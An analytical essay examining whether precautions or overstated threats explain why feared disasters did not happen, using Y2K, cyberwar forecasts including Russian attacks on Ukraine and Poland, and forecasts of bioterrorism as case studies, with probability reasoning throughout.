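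In July 2025, after almost 20 years, the United States stopped requiring most passengers to take off their shoes at airport security. Officials justified the change by citing better screening technology and other layers of security. Precautions can therefore be reversed, but in this case it was easier to argue that other measures had replaced the rule than that the rule had never been necessary.

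## Did little go wrong at Y2K because the problem was fixed?

When a government takes an expensive precaution and nothing goes wrong, supporters can say the precaution worked and critics can say there was never much danger. People have had this argument for more than 25 years about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. Y2K is an unusually clean test of the two explanations because everyone knew the date in advance and there was no adversary who might wait for a better moment. The only other explanation is that failures occurred and people did not disclose them.

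### The fault, the forecasts and the cost

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by writing years with two digits. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1950 would calculate 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, but 00 − 50 = −50 in 2000. A bank card that expired in "00" could look a century out of date. Some errors appeared early. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, mentions one in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992, a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88".

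People worried most about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps, lifts and power stations. Many of these chips measure elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Commerce Department, explains that a chip running at midnight might calculate an extremely long or negative interval. A chip switched off at midnight might work normally afterwards.

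Forecasts ranged from a few wrong bills to the end of civilisation. In February 1999, a special committee of the US Senate reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that it had no data to suggest a national collapse. It did expect some disruption, possibly including local power cuts, and thought other countries might fare worse. It also found that more than 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the problem. By November, Brown and Campbell at the Commerce Department expected no more than a brief effect on American economic growth. The quiet start to 2000 counts heavily against the survivalists' forecasts of collapse, somewhat against the Senate committee's forecast and hardly at all against the Commerce Department's.

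Brown and Campbell estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem, and were confident only that the total would be between $50 billion and $150 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that little evidence supports them.

### Countries and firms that did little

The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of this money was wasted. He had said before the event that the danger was exaggerated. His main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare had few serious problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. Quiggin says Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. In one survey, more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. Yet none of these groups reported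 widespread serious breakdowns.

Some defenders of the spending replied that less advanced countries had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin thinks this may be true of very poor countries but is absurd for Italy. He adds that the fault was most common in old software, so countries with older computers should have had the worst problems.

He also argues that the evidence was good enough by mid-1999 to justify a cheaper policy. Many programs work with future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so some failures were expected before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on January 1, 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. As 1999 went on, nobody reported a failure of a critical system. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

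With no critical failures in 1999, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about three on the number to expect that year. Gartner's figures imply 65/35 times as many from January 2000 onwards, so the upper bound for 2000 is about six. A bound that low for the whole world rules out the more dramatic forecasts.

The bound depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that critical failures would follow the same timetable as other failures. Brown and Campbell note that the early errors tended to be in forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can often manage without for a while. Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to peak around midnight on December 31. If only 10% of critical failures were due in 1999, the upper bound for later ones rises from six to 27.

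The other assumption is that systems due to fail in 2000 were in as good a state as those due to fail in 1999. But organisations had an obvious reason to repair the most urgent systems first. If repairs had already removed 90% of the critical faults due in 1999, the upper bound without repairs would have been 30 for 1999 and about 56 for 2000. The quiet months of 1999 were good evidence that the repair programme was working well enough, but much weaker evidence that repairs could safely stop.

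Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit if this saved money, and might face blame or a lawsuit if something broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything took almost no risk, because people would attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. Executives therefore had reason to spend the money whether the threat was large or small. This weakens the common argument that so many well-informed executives would not have spent so much on an imaginary problem, but it doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary.

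### Were the unprepared really unprepared?

Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, gives a different account of Italy, based on a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000. When Italy's coordinator began contacting the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies that depended on these utilities had apparently been working with them without anyone telling the government. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European organisations helped engineers repair essential equipment, and staff ran some power plants by hand.

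*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, admits that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". The committee thought forecasters had underestimated how much repair work foreign countries would do in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations had also set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty to deal with failures.

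Late starters could catch up because the work had become much cheaper. In 1996, repairing a line of code in business software cost $1 to $2, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to help governments share information. Automated tools later cut that to a few cents. Early starters had also found that only a few kinds of embedded system were at serious risk, so late starters did not have to check everything.

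The center also compared spending across countries, using the number of telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computer systems each had. In 1999 the United States spent $195 per line and Italy spent $97, so Italy's spending was substantial. But Americans had also spent heavily in earlier years, and their total of about $100 billion comes to about $580 per line.

Bulgaria, which spent $2 per line, supports Quiggin's argument better than Italy does. Even if a dollar bought thirty times as much repair work there as it had bought the early starters, Bulgaria did the equivalent of only $60 of work per line. The only Bulgarian problem the Senate committee listed was that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Bulgaria may have had fewer computers per telephone than the United States, but the comparison still suggests that a country could avoid serious trouble with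 much less work than Americans did.

Quiggin has a good reply to the argument about late starters. He asks why Australia didn't also wait for others to develop the tools and then do the job cheaply, if that was possible. But somebody had to develop the tools first, and the Cooperation Center says that the early starters were the countries that depended most on computers and could least risk waiting.

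### What people found before midnight

The faults that engineers found in advance are the best evidence that the threat was real. Thomas lists many of them. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards that expired after 1999. BP's exploration business found a fault on its oil platforms that would have been so disruptive that finding it justified the company's whole Y2K programme.

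Thomas had a professional stake in this work, and some of his examples come from unnamed colleagues or from websites. He also concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. But several of his examples come from organisations with no obvious reason to invent them, such as the Ministry of Defence, which had to admit that Britain might have been vulnerable to air attack.

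However, a Y2K fault would not necessarily have caused a disaster. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tested a reactor's computers by setting their clocks to January 1, 2000. The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. The same shutdown on the actual date would have cost the utility money and might have left customers short of power, but a reactor that shuts itself down is working as designed. Quiggin points out that engineers usually design critical equipment to go into its safest state when something fails.

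Companies also switched off a lot of equipment on the night itself as a precaution, and Umpleby cites a report that electricity consumption was only a third of its normal level. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had plenty of spare capacity and customers noticed nothing. The night was therefore an easier test of the power grid than a normal working day would have been.

### Unreported failures

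Many more computers failed than the public knew about. Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, as saying that surveys before the new year had found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and that the public was unaware of virtually all of them. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries officially reported no incidents, including Britain, Germany and Australia, although reliable news services had reported many there. The Senate committee commented that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report problems. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that some people had been too embarrassed to mention their problems and that others had later denied them, according to the Deseret News.

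The committee's list includes surveys in which about 5% of British firms had computer failures, and a report of malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. So some firms that did not prepare did have failures, but mostly ones they could fix or work around in a few days. The President's Council thought the 70% figure showed how easily companies could repair most Y2K faults without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin replies that because repairs were so easy, most companies could have waited for something to break.

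Although a company can hide a small error such as a wrong invoice, underreporting is a poor explanation for the lack of serious disruption, because no government could hide a week-long power cut in Milan.

Y2K caused some serious harm that nobody could have known about in the first week of January 2000, when some people were already declaring it harmless. From that month, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Thomas says the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the condition.

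The lists of incidents probably also include some failures that had nothing to do with Y2K. Computers break down every day, and people all over the world were looking for problems that weekend. The Senate committee says it could not verify each incident or attribute it to the date change. Its list includes a 30-minute power cut in Nevada, which might have happened anyway.

### Overstated and averted

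The danger from embedded chips was greatly overstated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A British government campaign estimated that there were about seven billion embedded systems in the world, so the forecasts implied at least 140 million failures and the later figure about 70,000. Some of the equipment in the later tests may already have been repaired, but repairs could explain the whole difference only if they had removed at least 99.95% of the faults.

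Part of the error came from the word "failure". The Cooperation Center says for embedded chips it often meant managers would get incorrect information, not that a service would stop. Quiggin adds that equipment that depended critically on the date would have broken down whenever someone changed its battery. People could therefore have worked out in advance that such equipment was rare.

Forecasts of chain reactions were also too pessimistic. Thomas thinks chain reactions did not happen partly because large companies had repaired the systems linking them to their suppliers. But he accepts that computer systems depended on each other less than people had feared.

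The repairs probably prevented a lot of trouble with payments, payrolls, bills and benefits, because the systems that handle them use dates constantly. In May 1997, only 21% of the US government's most important systems were ready for 2000. By December 1999, 99.9% were, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the GAO, the government's audit office. Not all of the 79% that weren't ready in 1997 would have failed, but it is hard to believe that so many unrepaired systems would have caused only the minor errors that agencies reported in January 2000.

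The fault did cause errors where users had not made the repairs. By mid-February 2000, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 submitters. Officials traced most of these to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. Some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their credit card software charged customers twice. The upgrades therefore worked, but the usual result of doing nothing was a rejected claim or a double charge.

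It is less clear what would have happened if nobody had repaired their systems. In February 1999 the Senate committee estimated that an organisation would need three to 15 days to recover from a critical failure. One small firm can find a programmer in that time, but thousands of large firms could not all find one in the same week. Brown and Campbell warned that simultaneous failures could exceed the capacity to fix them. Small firms may have been able to wait for failures partly because large organisations had made their repairs in advance.

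The two sides are closer than they first appear. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepts in *Y2K* that it was important to fix critical systems in large organisations, but he objects to the effort that went into everything else, including checks on microwave ovens. On this evidence he is probably right that Americans could have spent much less, but nobody knows how much less. He notes that almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

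### Comparing the protected with the unprotected

Umpleby calls Y2K a large-scale social experiment. More precisely, it was a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed between groups that took different precautions. Such comparisons are the best general way to find out whether a precaution is the reason little went wrong, because the protected group alone provides almost no evidence.

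Here is a worked example. Suppose that an unrepaired power company has a 20% chance of a serious failure if the threat is large and a 0.1% chance if it is small. Suppose also that repairs prevent 99% of failures, and that companies fail independently. Twenty companies then get through the night without a serious failure:

| The 20 companies | Chance if the threat is large | Chance if the threat is small | Likelihood ratio for a small threat |
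|---|---|---|---|
| All repaired | 96% | Almost 100% | 1.04 to 1 |
| None repaired | 1.2% | 98% | 85 to 1 |
| 50% chance that all were secretly repaired | 49% | 99% | 2 to 1 |

Twenty nights without failures at repaired companies are almost no evidence that the threat was overstated, while the same record at unrepaired companies is nearly conclusive. The last row shows why Umpleby's story about the Italian utilities matters. If there is an even chance that someone had quietly repaired all of the "unprotected" companies, their record loses most of its value as evidence. Anyone making such a comparison should therefore check what the unprotected group actually did rather than rely on what its government announced.

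The groups also have to be similar in other ways, because people usually take more precautions when they have more to lose. Brown and Campbell found that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport had invested the most, while schools and small businesses had done less. If a school with a few computers does nothing and has no trouble, that doesn't show that a bank could safely have done nothing. Simply comparing the two would make the precautions look less useful than they were.

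Repairs made by some organizations can also protect others. An Italian firm that did nothing still benefited if its suppliers and power company had fixed their systems. As with vaccination, the unprotected may be safe because most others are protected. The comparison then shows that one more firm could safely have skipped the repairs, but not that all of them could.

Finally, precautions can do harm, which has to be weighed against their benefits. Brown and Campbell report that 5% to 10% of software still had defects after repair and extensive checks. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the start of 2000.

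Engineers could avoid most of these difficulties by setting a system's clock forward before they repaired it, as the Swedish utility did. When the carmaker Chrysler tried this at one of its plants in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Repeating the test after the repair compares the same equipment with and without the fix, so differences between countries, suppliers and reporting habits do not matter. The test shows whether there was anything to fix, but not how well people would have coped with thousands of failures at once.

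## How have forecasts of cyberwar fared?

Most people who predicted "cyberwar" meant that one country would cripple another with computer attacks. Nobody can test such a forecast the way engineers could test for Y2K, by setting a clock forward, and few of the forecasters named a date. Years without such an attack don't settle the question either, because attackers may be waiting, deterred, or already inside a network undetected. The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence than those quiet years, because Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers and has been fighting a large war since February 2022 against a neighbour that relies on computers.

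### Warnings with and without dates

Winn Schwartau, a security analyst, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. By June 1996 the director of the CIA, John Deutch, was using the phrase too, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" They gave no date and mainly predicted that armies would win by knowing more than their enemies and disrupting enemy communications. Later writers used "cyberwar" to mean hackers blacking out cities.

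In the best-known warning, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, US defense secretary Leon Panetta (2012) told business executives that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across much of the country. He said that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that killed people and paralysed the nation. Everyone would know if that happened, but Panetta said only that it could, and he gave no date beyond calling the present "a pre-9/11 moment". He was also urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to stress the worst case.

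The events Panetta cited were less dramatic. The attack on Saudi Aramco two months earlier had ruined more than 30,000 computers. He also said that intruders had got into some of the control systems that run American infrastructure.

Two surveys set deadlines for their forecasts. In Pew Research Center (2005), 66% of experts agreed that at least one devastating attack would hit the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. SC Media's *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!* noted that nobody had defined "devastating". Pew Research Center (2014) asked a better question. It asked whether a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself by 2025, and it defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Lever (2014), in *'Major' hacking attack in US looms*, reported that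 61% said yes. The 61% is the share of respondents who expected such an attack, not the probability they gave it, and the respondents were volunteers, some of them from Pew's mailing list.

Throughout, sceptics cited the absence of attacks. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that the menacing scenarios had remained only scenarios. OODA Loop summarises a better argument from James Lewis, a former Clinton administration official. Since he first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995, there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks but no big headlines about cyberterrorism. The terrorists were clearly willing to attack but kept choosing other methods. By the rule of three, at most about one international terrorist attack in 600 was a major cyberattack. This is good evidence about the threat from terrorists, but not about the threat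 from governments.

### Does the answer depend on what counts as war?

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, the political scientist Thomas Rid (2012) argued that cyberwar had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. By his definition, an act of war has to be potentially lethal, instrumental (a means of forcing the enemy to do something) and political. He reviewed the known cases, such as the floods of traffic that blocked Estonian government and bank websites in 2007, and concluded that no cyberattack on record was an act of war on its own. He classed the politically motivated ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

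John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2012) that war need not be lethal. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked Schweinfurt, the centre of German ball-bearing production. The raids killed 479 people on the ground, but their aim was to destroy the factories, and the deaths did nothing to achieve it. If attacks on things are sabotage and only attacks on people are war, the Schweinfurt raids were not acts of war, which is absurd. Stone concluded that a cyberattack that only breaks things could be an act of war.

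Rid requires only that an act of war be *potentially* lethal, as a bombing raid is, so the example does not quite refute him. But Stone is right that much depends on the definition. A winter power cut could kill people, so it might count as an act of war under a broad reading of "potentially lethal". Rid also counts only attacks that amount to war on their own, so a cyberattack that helped an invasion succeed would not refute him, however much damage it did.

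Despite his title, Stone says only that cyberwar *could* happen, so he and Rid hardly disagree about what to expect. Rid's empirical claim that computer attacks had done far less harm than people feared holds under any definition of war. A power company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know how long an attack might cut off power, whether or not the attack counts as war.

### What happened before 2022

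By the time Rid wrote, Stuxnet had shown that code could break machinery. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

In December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, a more automated attack on a substation blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

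The most expensive attack was NotPetya in June 2017. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

After these attacks, the scenarios were no longer purely hypothetical. But the attacks were also precursors, so they provide some evidence of the likely size of larger ones. The blackouts lasted hours rather than weeks because engineers could still operate the equipment by hand. NotPetya did far more damage, but much of it fell on companies outside the conflict. Martin Libicki had anticipated this problem in a study for the US Air Force. In RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), he says that attackers cannot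 match means to ends in cyberwar, which makes it unsuitable for strategic warfare. He thought cyberwar was better for bothering an enemy than for disarming one.

### The opening blow in Ukraine

Jaclyn Kerr (2023) recounts in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* that many experts predicted a catastrophic wave of cyberattacks when Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border in early 2022. They had good reasons, since Russia had already used Ukraine as a testing ground and its hackers had repeatedly broken into the networks of American utilities. Russia also had strong reason to use any capabilities it had been saving, because the invasion was the kind of high-stakes occasion that justifies using them in Axelrod and Iliev's timing model.

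An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian military intelligence disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut connections in several other European countries. Around the same time, Russian hackers released many "wipers", programs that delete the data on a computer.

It is still unclear how much the Viasat attack achieved. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later agreed with a colleague that they had no information showing that the attack had worsened communications within the military. Jon Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, quotes one expert who thought the attack was perhaps the most strategically important wartime cyberattack ever, and another who thought it gave Russia no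 military advantage.

Bateman judges that the wipers may have added to the general chaos, although the organisations they hit reportedly suffered only limited disruption. Within a few weeks, the attacks became much less frequent, less damaging and less inventive, though they were still far more common than before the war. Attacks did occur, but without serious damage, and some commentators described them as the dog that didn't bark. Kerr thinks much of the disagreement among experts arose because people at technology companies and in government, who called it a full-scale cyberwar, were mostly counting attacks, while the sceptics were looking at their effect on the fighting.

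Some damage may also have gone unreported. Bateman assumes that many Russian operations went undetected, but he doesn't assume that these were orders of magnitude more effective than the known ones. He also looks for indirect traces. For example, if hackers were secretly giving Russian artillery the positions of Ukrainian units, the pattern of its fire might show it. The evidence suggests that the artillery relied mainly on drones and other sources instead.

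Bateman's paper covers only about the first nine months of the war. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service, some of them for days. The attack was much more successful than any Bateman had seen, but it did not change the course of the war either.

### Why was the effect so small?

There are four main explanations, and they have very different implications for other wars.

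| Explanation | If it is right |
|---|---|
| Russia planned badly or had too few hackers | A better-prepared attacker could do much more |
| Ukraine and its allies defended well | A less prepared country could suffer much more |
| Missiles are more effective | Attackers who cannot use missiles may still rely on hackers |
| Cyberattacks cannot cripple a country | The forecasts were wrong about other wars too |

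Bateman finds evidence for all of them. He thinks Russia could keep up the necessary pace of attacks for weeks at most, and that it made this worse by continuing to hack targets elsewhere. Ukraine had spent years improving its defences and received unprecedented help from foreign governments and technology companies. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials announced they had stopped an attempt to black out part of the grid.

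Russian hackers mostly attacked the same kinds of target as Russian missiles, such as power, transport and communications, but in almost every category the physical attacks seem to have done orders of magnitude more damage. This was apparently still true in December 2026, when Industrial Cyber Brief's *Russian hackers named in attack on Kyiv electricity utility website* (2026) summarised a report that hackers had disrupted an online service of Kyiv's electricity distributor. Residents were using the service to cope with long power cuts caused by Russian strikes.

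Bateman is reluctant to pick one explanation. He thinks cyberattacks might not have been much more useful to Russia even without several of the obstacles. That favours the view that the theory was wrong. Libicki published his study thirteen years before the invasion, so it deserves more weight here than explanations people thought of afterwards.

How far someone should change their mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose an analyst in January 2022 thought there was a 50% chance that cyberattacks could cripple a country at war. Even if they could, Russia would have to plan well and get past Ukraine's defences. If the analyst gave each of these a 90% chance, the chance of a crippling attack was 81% if such attacks were possible. When none came, the analyst's confidence that they were possible should have fallen from 50% to 16%. If the analyst gave each only a 50% chance, it should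 have fallen only to 43%.

People who confidently predicted a devastating opening blow were in effect using the higher figures. They can't now keep their belief almost unchanged by citing poor planning and strong defences, unless they have learned something else that makes those explanations more likely. To some extent they have, because Russia's army also performed badly in ways that had nothing to do with computers, which is independent evidence that its planning was poor.

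### Intruders who had not struck

In May 2023, Microsoft announced that a Chinese state group it named Volt Typhoon had got into American infrastructure networks. The following February, US agencies said that the group had entered the systems of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. It avoided detection by using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the computers, rather than programs that antivirus software might recognise.

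The agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They argued that the targets did not fit ordinary spying, since a water company has little information worth five years of espionage. If they are right, Volt Typhoon is a real example of the patient attacker in the timing model. Someone who inferred in 2022 from the lack of sabotage that China had no way into American water systems would have been wrong.

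The discovery is strong evidence of access and fairly good evidence of intent, but weaker evidence that sabotage would work. After getting into a company's office network, attackers still have to reach the control systems and do damage that engineers can't quickly repair. Russia had years of access to Ukrainian networks but achieved little in 2022. Bateman notes that China's cyber forces are probably larger than Russia's but have carried out far fewer destructive attacks, and that their inexperience might cause them to bungle the start of an invasion of Taiwan.

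### The attacks on Poland

If Russia prefers missiles to hacking, hacking should matter more where firing missiles would be too dangerous, as in Poland, a NATO member. On December 29, 2025, during severe winter weather, attackers hit about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes two wipers, or data-destroying programs, that the attackers used.

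The first accounts were fairly reassuring. Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, wrote that the attackers had only disrupted communications and that electricity and heat had kept flowing. But in August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that attackers had also entered a second heat and power plant in December 2025, through a private mobile network. According to Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026), they stopped a turbine at the plant, which heats about 50,000 residents. So for more than seven months, even someone who had read every public report would have underestimated what the attackers had done.

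Identifying the attackers was slow too. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, but The Hacker News (2026) noted that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group. Britain and the European Union did not formally blame Centre 16 until July (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB*, 2026). An attacker who expects months of uncertainty has less reason to fear retaliation. In November, WP Wiadomości's *Cyberataki na sklepy to nie przypadek. Tak działała Rosja w przeszłości* (2026) also linked Russia to cyberattacks on shops in western Europe, for which Russia had not admitted responsibility.

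The Polish attacks show that somebody was willing to sabotage a NATO country's energy supply in winter. They also fit the earlier pattern, in which attackers get into important systems and cause some damage, but most people never notice.

### Which forecasts have failed?

The warnings that a catastrophe was imminent have proved wrong. Panetta warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor fourteen years ago. If he meant that one should happen about every two years, the chance of fourteen years without one would be about 0.1%. But if he meant once every twenty years, the chance would be 50%, so the absence of an attack is only weak evidence against that forecast.

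The majority in Pew's 2005 survey was wrong in any ordinary sense of "devastating", since no cyberattack had seriously damaged the American grid or the internet by 2015. The 2014 majority was probably wrong too. NotPetya came closest, but its $10 billion cost was below the threshold and fell on many countries, and it left none of them unable to defend itself. Lewis has been right about terrorists so far, and Rid's forecast still holds. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's forecast also holds if read as they meant it, because drones that find targets for artillery are a good example of an army winning by knowing more.

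Panetta's worst case is harder to judge because he imagined cyberattacks combined with a physical attack on the United States. The country has not fought Russia or China in the fourteen years since he spoke, so it has had almost no exposure to the kind of war in which either would have the most reason to attempt this. The war in Ukraine is the closest test, and it is evidence that paralysis by cyberattack is much less likely than Panetta suggested. It is weaker evidence about Taiwan, which is more technologically advanced than Ukraine but is also an island. Bateman asks whether Western technology companies would be as willing to help in a war with China, and whether they could reach Taiwan without a land route.

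## Why have mass-casualty bioterror attacks been so rare?

Most warnings of cyberwar had no deadline, but two well-known forecasts of biological disaster did. One opens the executive summary of *World at Risk* (2008), a report by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. Congress had set up the commission, and former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led it. The commission concluded that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought terrorists were more likely to get and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

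### The 2013 forecast

Whether this forecast failed depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Graham and Talent (2008) told the Senate in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* that the term covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and they counted natural poisons as biological. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said the prediction relied on a government estimate in which an attack could be a single letter that killed one or several people.

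On that reading, the forecast arguably came true in April 2013, when a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama, a senator and a judge. But the letters hurt nobody, and the sender was trying to frame a rival, which is hardly terrorism. In a report card on the government's progress, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) had expected a much worse attack, probably biological, that would "fundamentally change the character of life" in the world's democracies. No such attack had happened by the end of 2013, and none has happened since.

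The word "unless" could have made the forecast impossible to refute, because its defenders could say that the world had acted in time. That defence is difficult because Graham and Talent wrote in the report card, fourteen months into the five years, that the risk had continued to grow. They also gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack.

If the forecast chance of an attack within five years was 50%, five years without one is weak evidence that the forecast was too high. The longer record is stronger evidence, because a 50% chance over five years is a rate of about 0.14 attacks a year, and at that rate the chance of reaching December 2026 without an attack was only 8%.

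Graham and Talent had also told the Senate that officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, although a group might quickly become able to if it recruited scientists from a government weapons programme. This was a good reason to doubt their forecast, which depended heavily on terrorists recruiting such scientists within five years.

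### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on the other forecast. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning before 2021, would kill or injure a million people in the space of six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Covid-19 began in time and caused well over a million casualties, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or had spread naturally from animals.

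Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, says that he and Rees quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would make Rees the winner, but they had set no rules for deciding the origin. In 2022 they adopted the terms of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The question resolved "No" on January 2, 2025, so Pinker won.

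Shortly before the deadline, however, Pinker put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought a leak had become the more likely explanation. Both men still expected Rees to lose the bet, though he had probably deserved to win, because the test was unlikely to detect a leak even if one had happened. Ridley went through the list of agencies and concluded that none would take a position, whatever the truth. Suppose there was a 5% chance that two agencies would endorse the leak explanation if it was true, and no chance if it was false. Their silence should then have lowered Pinker's estimate only from 60% to 59%.

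Later assessments have not settled the question. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that this judgement came from a new analysis of existing intelligence and that the agency still considered both origins plausible. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin. In *COVID's origins* (University of Nebraska Medical Center), its members add that nobody can be certain without more data. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, still favoured a natural origin in a 2026 poll, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. Pinker won the bet under the agreed rule, but nobody knows whether Rees's prediction was right.

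Even if the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, the leak would have been an accident, so the bet is little evidence of whether anyone will attack on purpose. But the pandemic showed that a new virus can kill millions. Sceptics about bioterrorism therefore have to argue that attackers are unlikely to try or to succeed, not that the harm would be small.

### Three attacks and how long they took to recognise

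| Attack | Casualties | Delay before recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, 1984 | 751 ill, no deaths | About a year |
| Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release in Tokyo, 1993 | No known cases | Years; laboratory tests began in 1999 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | 22 cases, including five deaths | 16 days from the first known mailing to the first confirmed case |

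The Oregon attackers were followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who wanted to keep local people from voting in a county election. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025) recount in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* that doctors identified salmonella within four days of the first reports. In November 1984 investigators blamed poor food handling, although this fitted the evidence badly. Customers at ten restaurants had fallen ill, but people who ordered takeaways or attended banquets at the same restaurants had not. When a congressman accused the cult in February 1985, critics called him paranoid. Investigators learned that the outbreak was deliberate only when the cult was collapsing and members confessed. A full medical account, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), appeared almost 13 years after the outbreak.

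In 1993, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, released anthrax in Tokyo. A sample was collected at the time, but microbiologists did not test it for anthrax until 1999 to 2001, after cult members had told the authorities about the attack. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) also report, in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, that a 1999 search for human cases found none.

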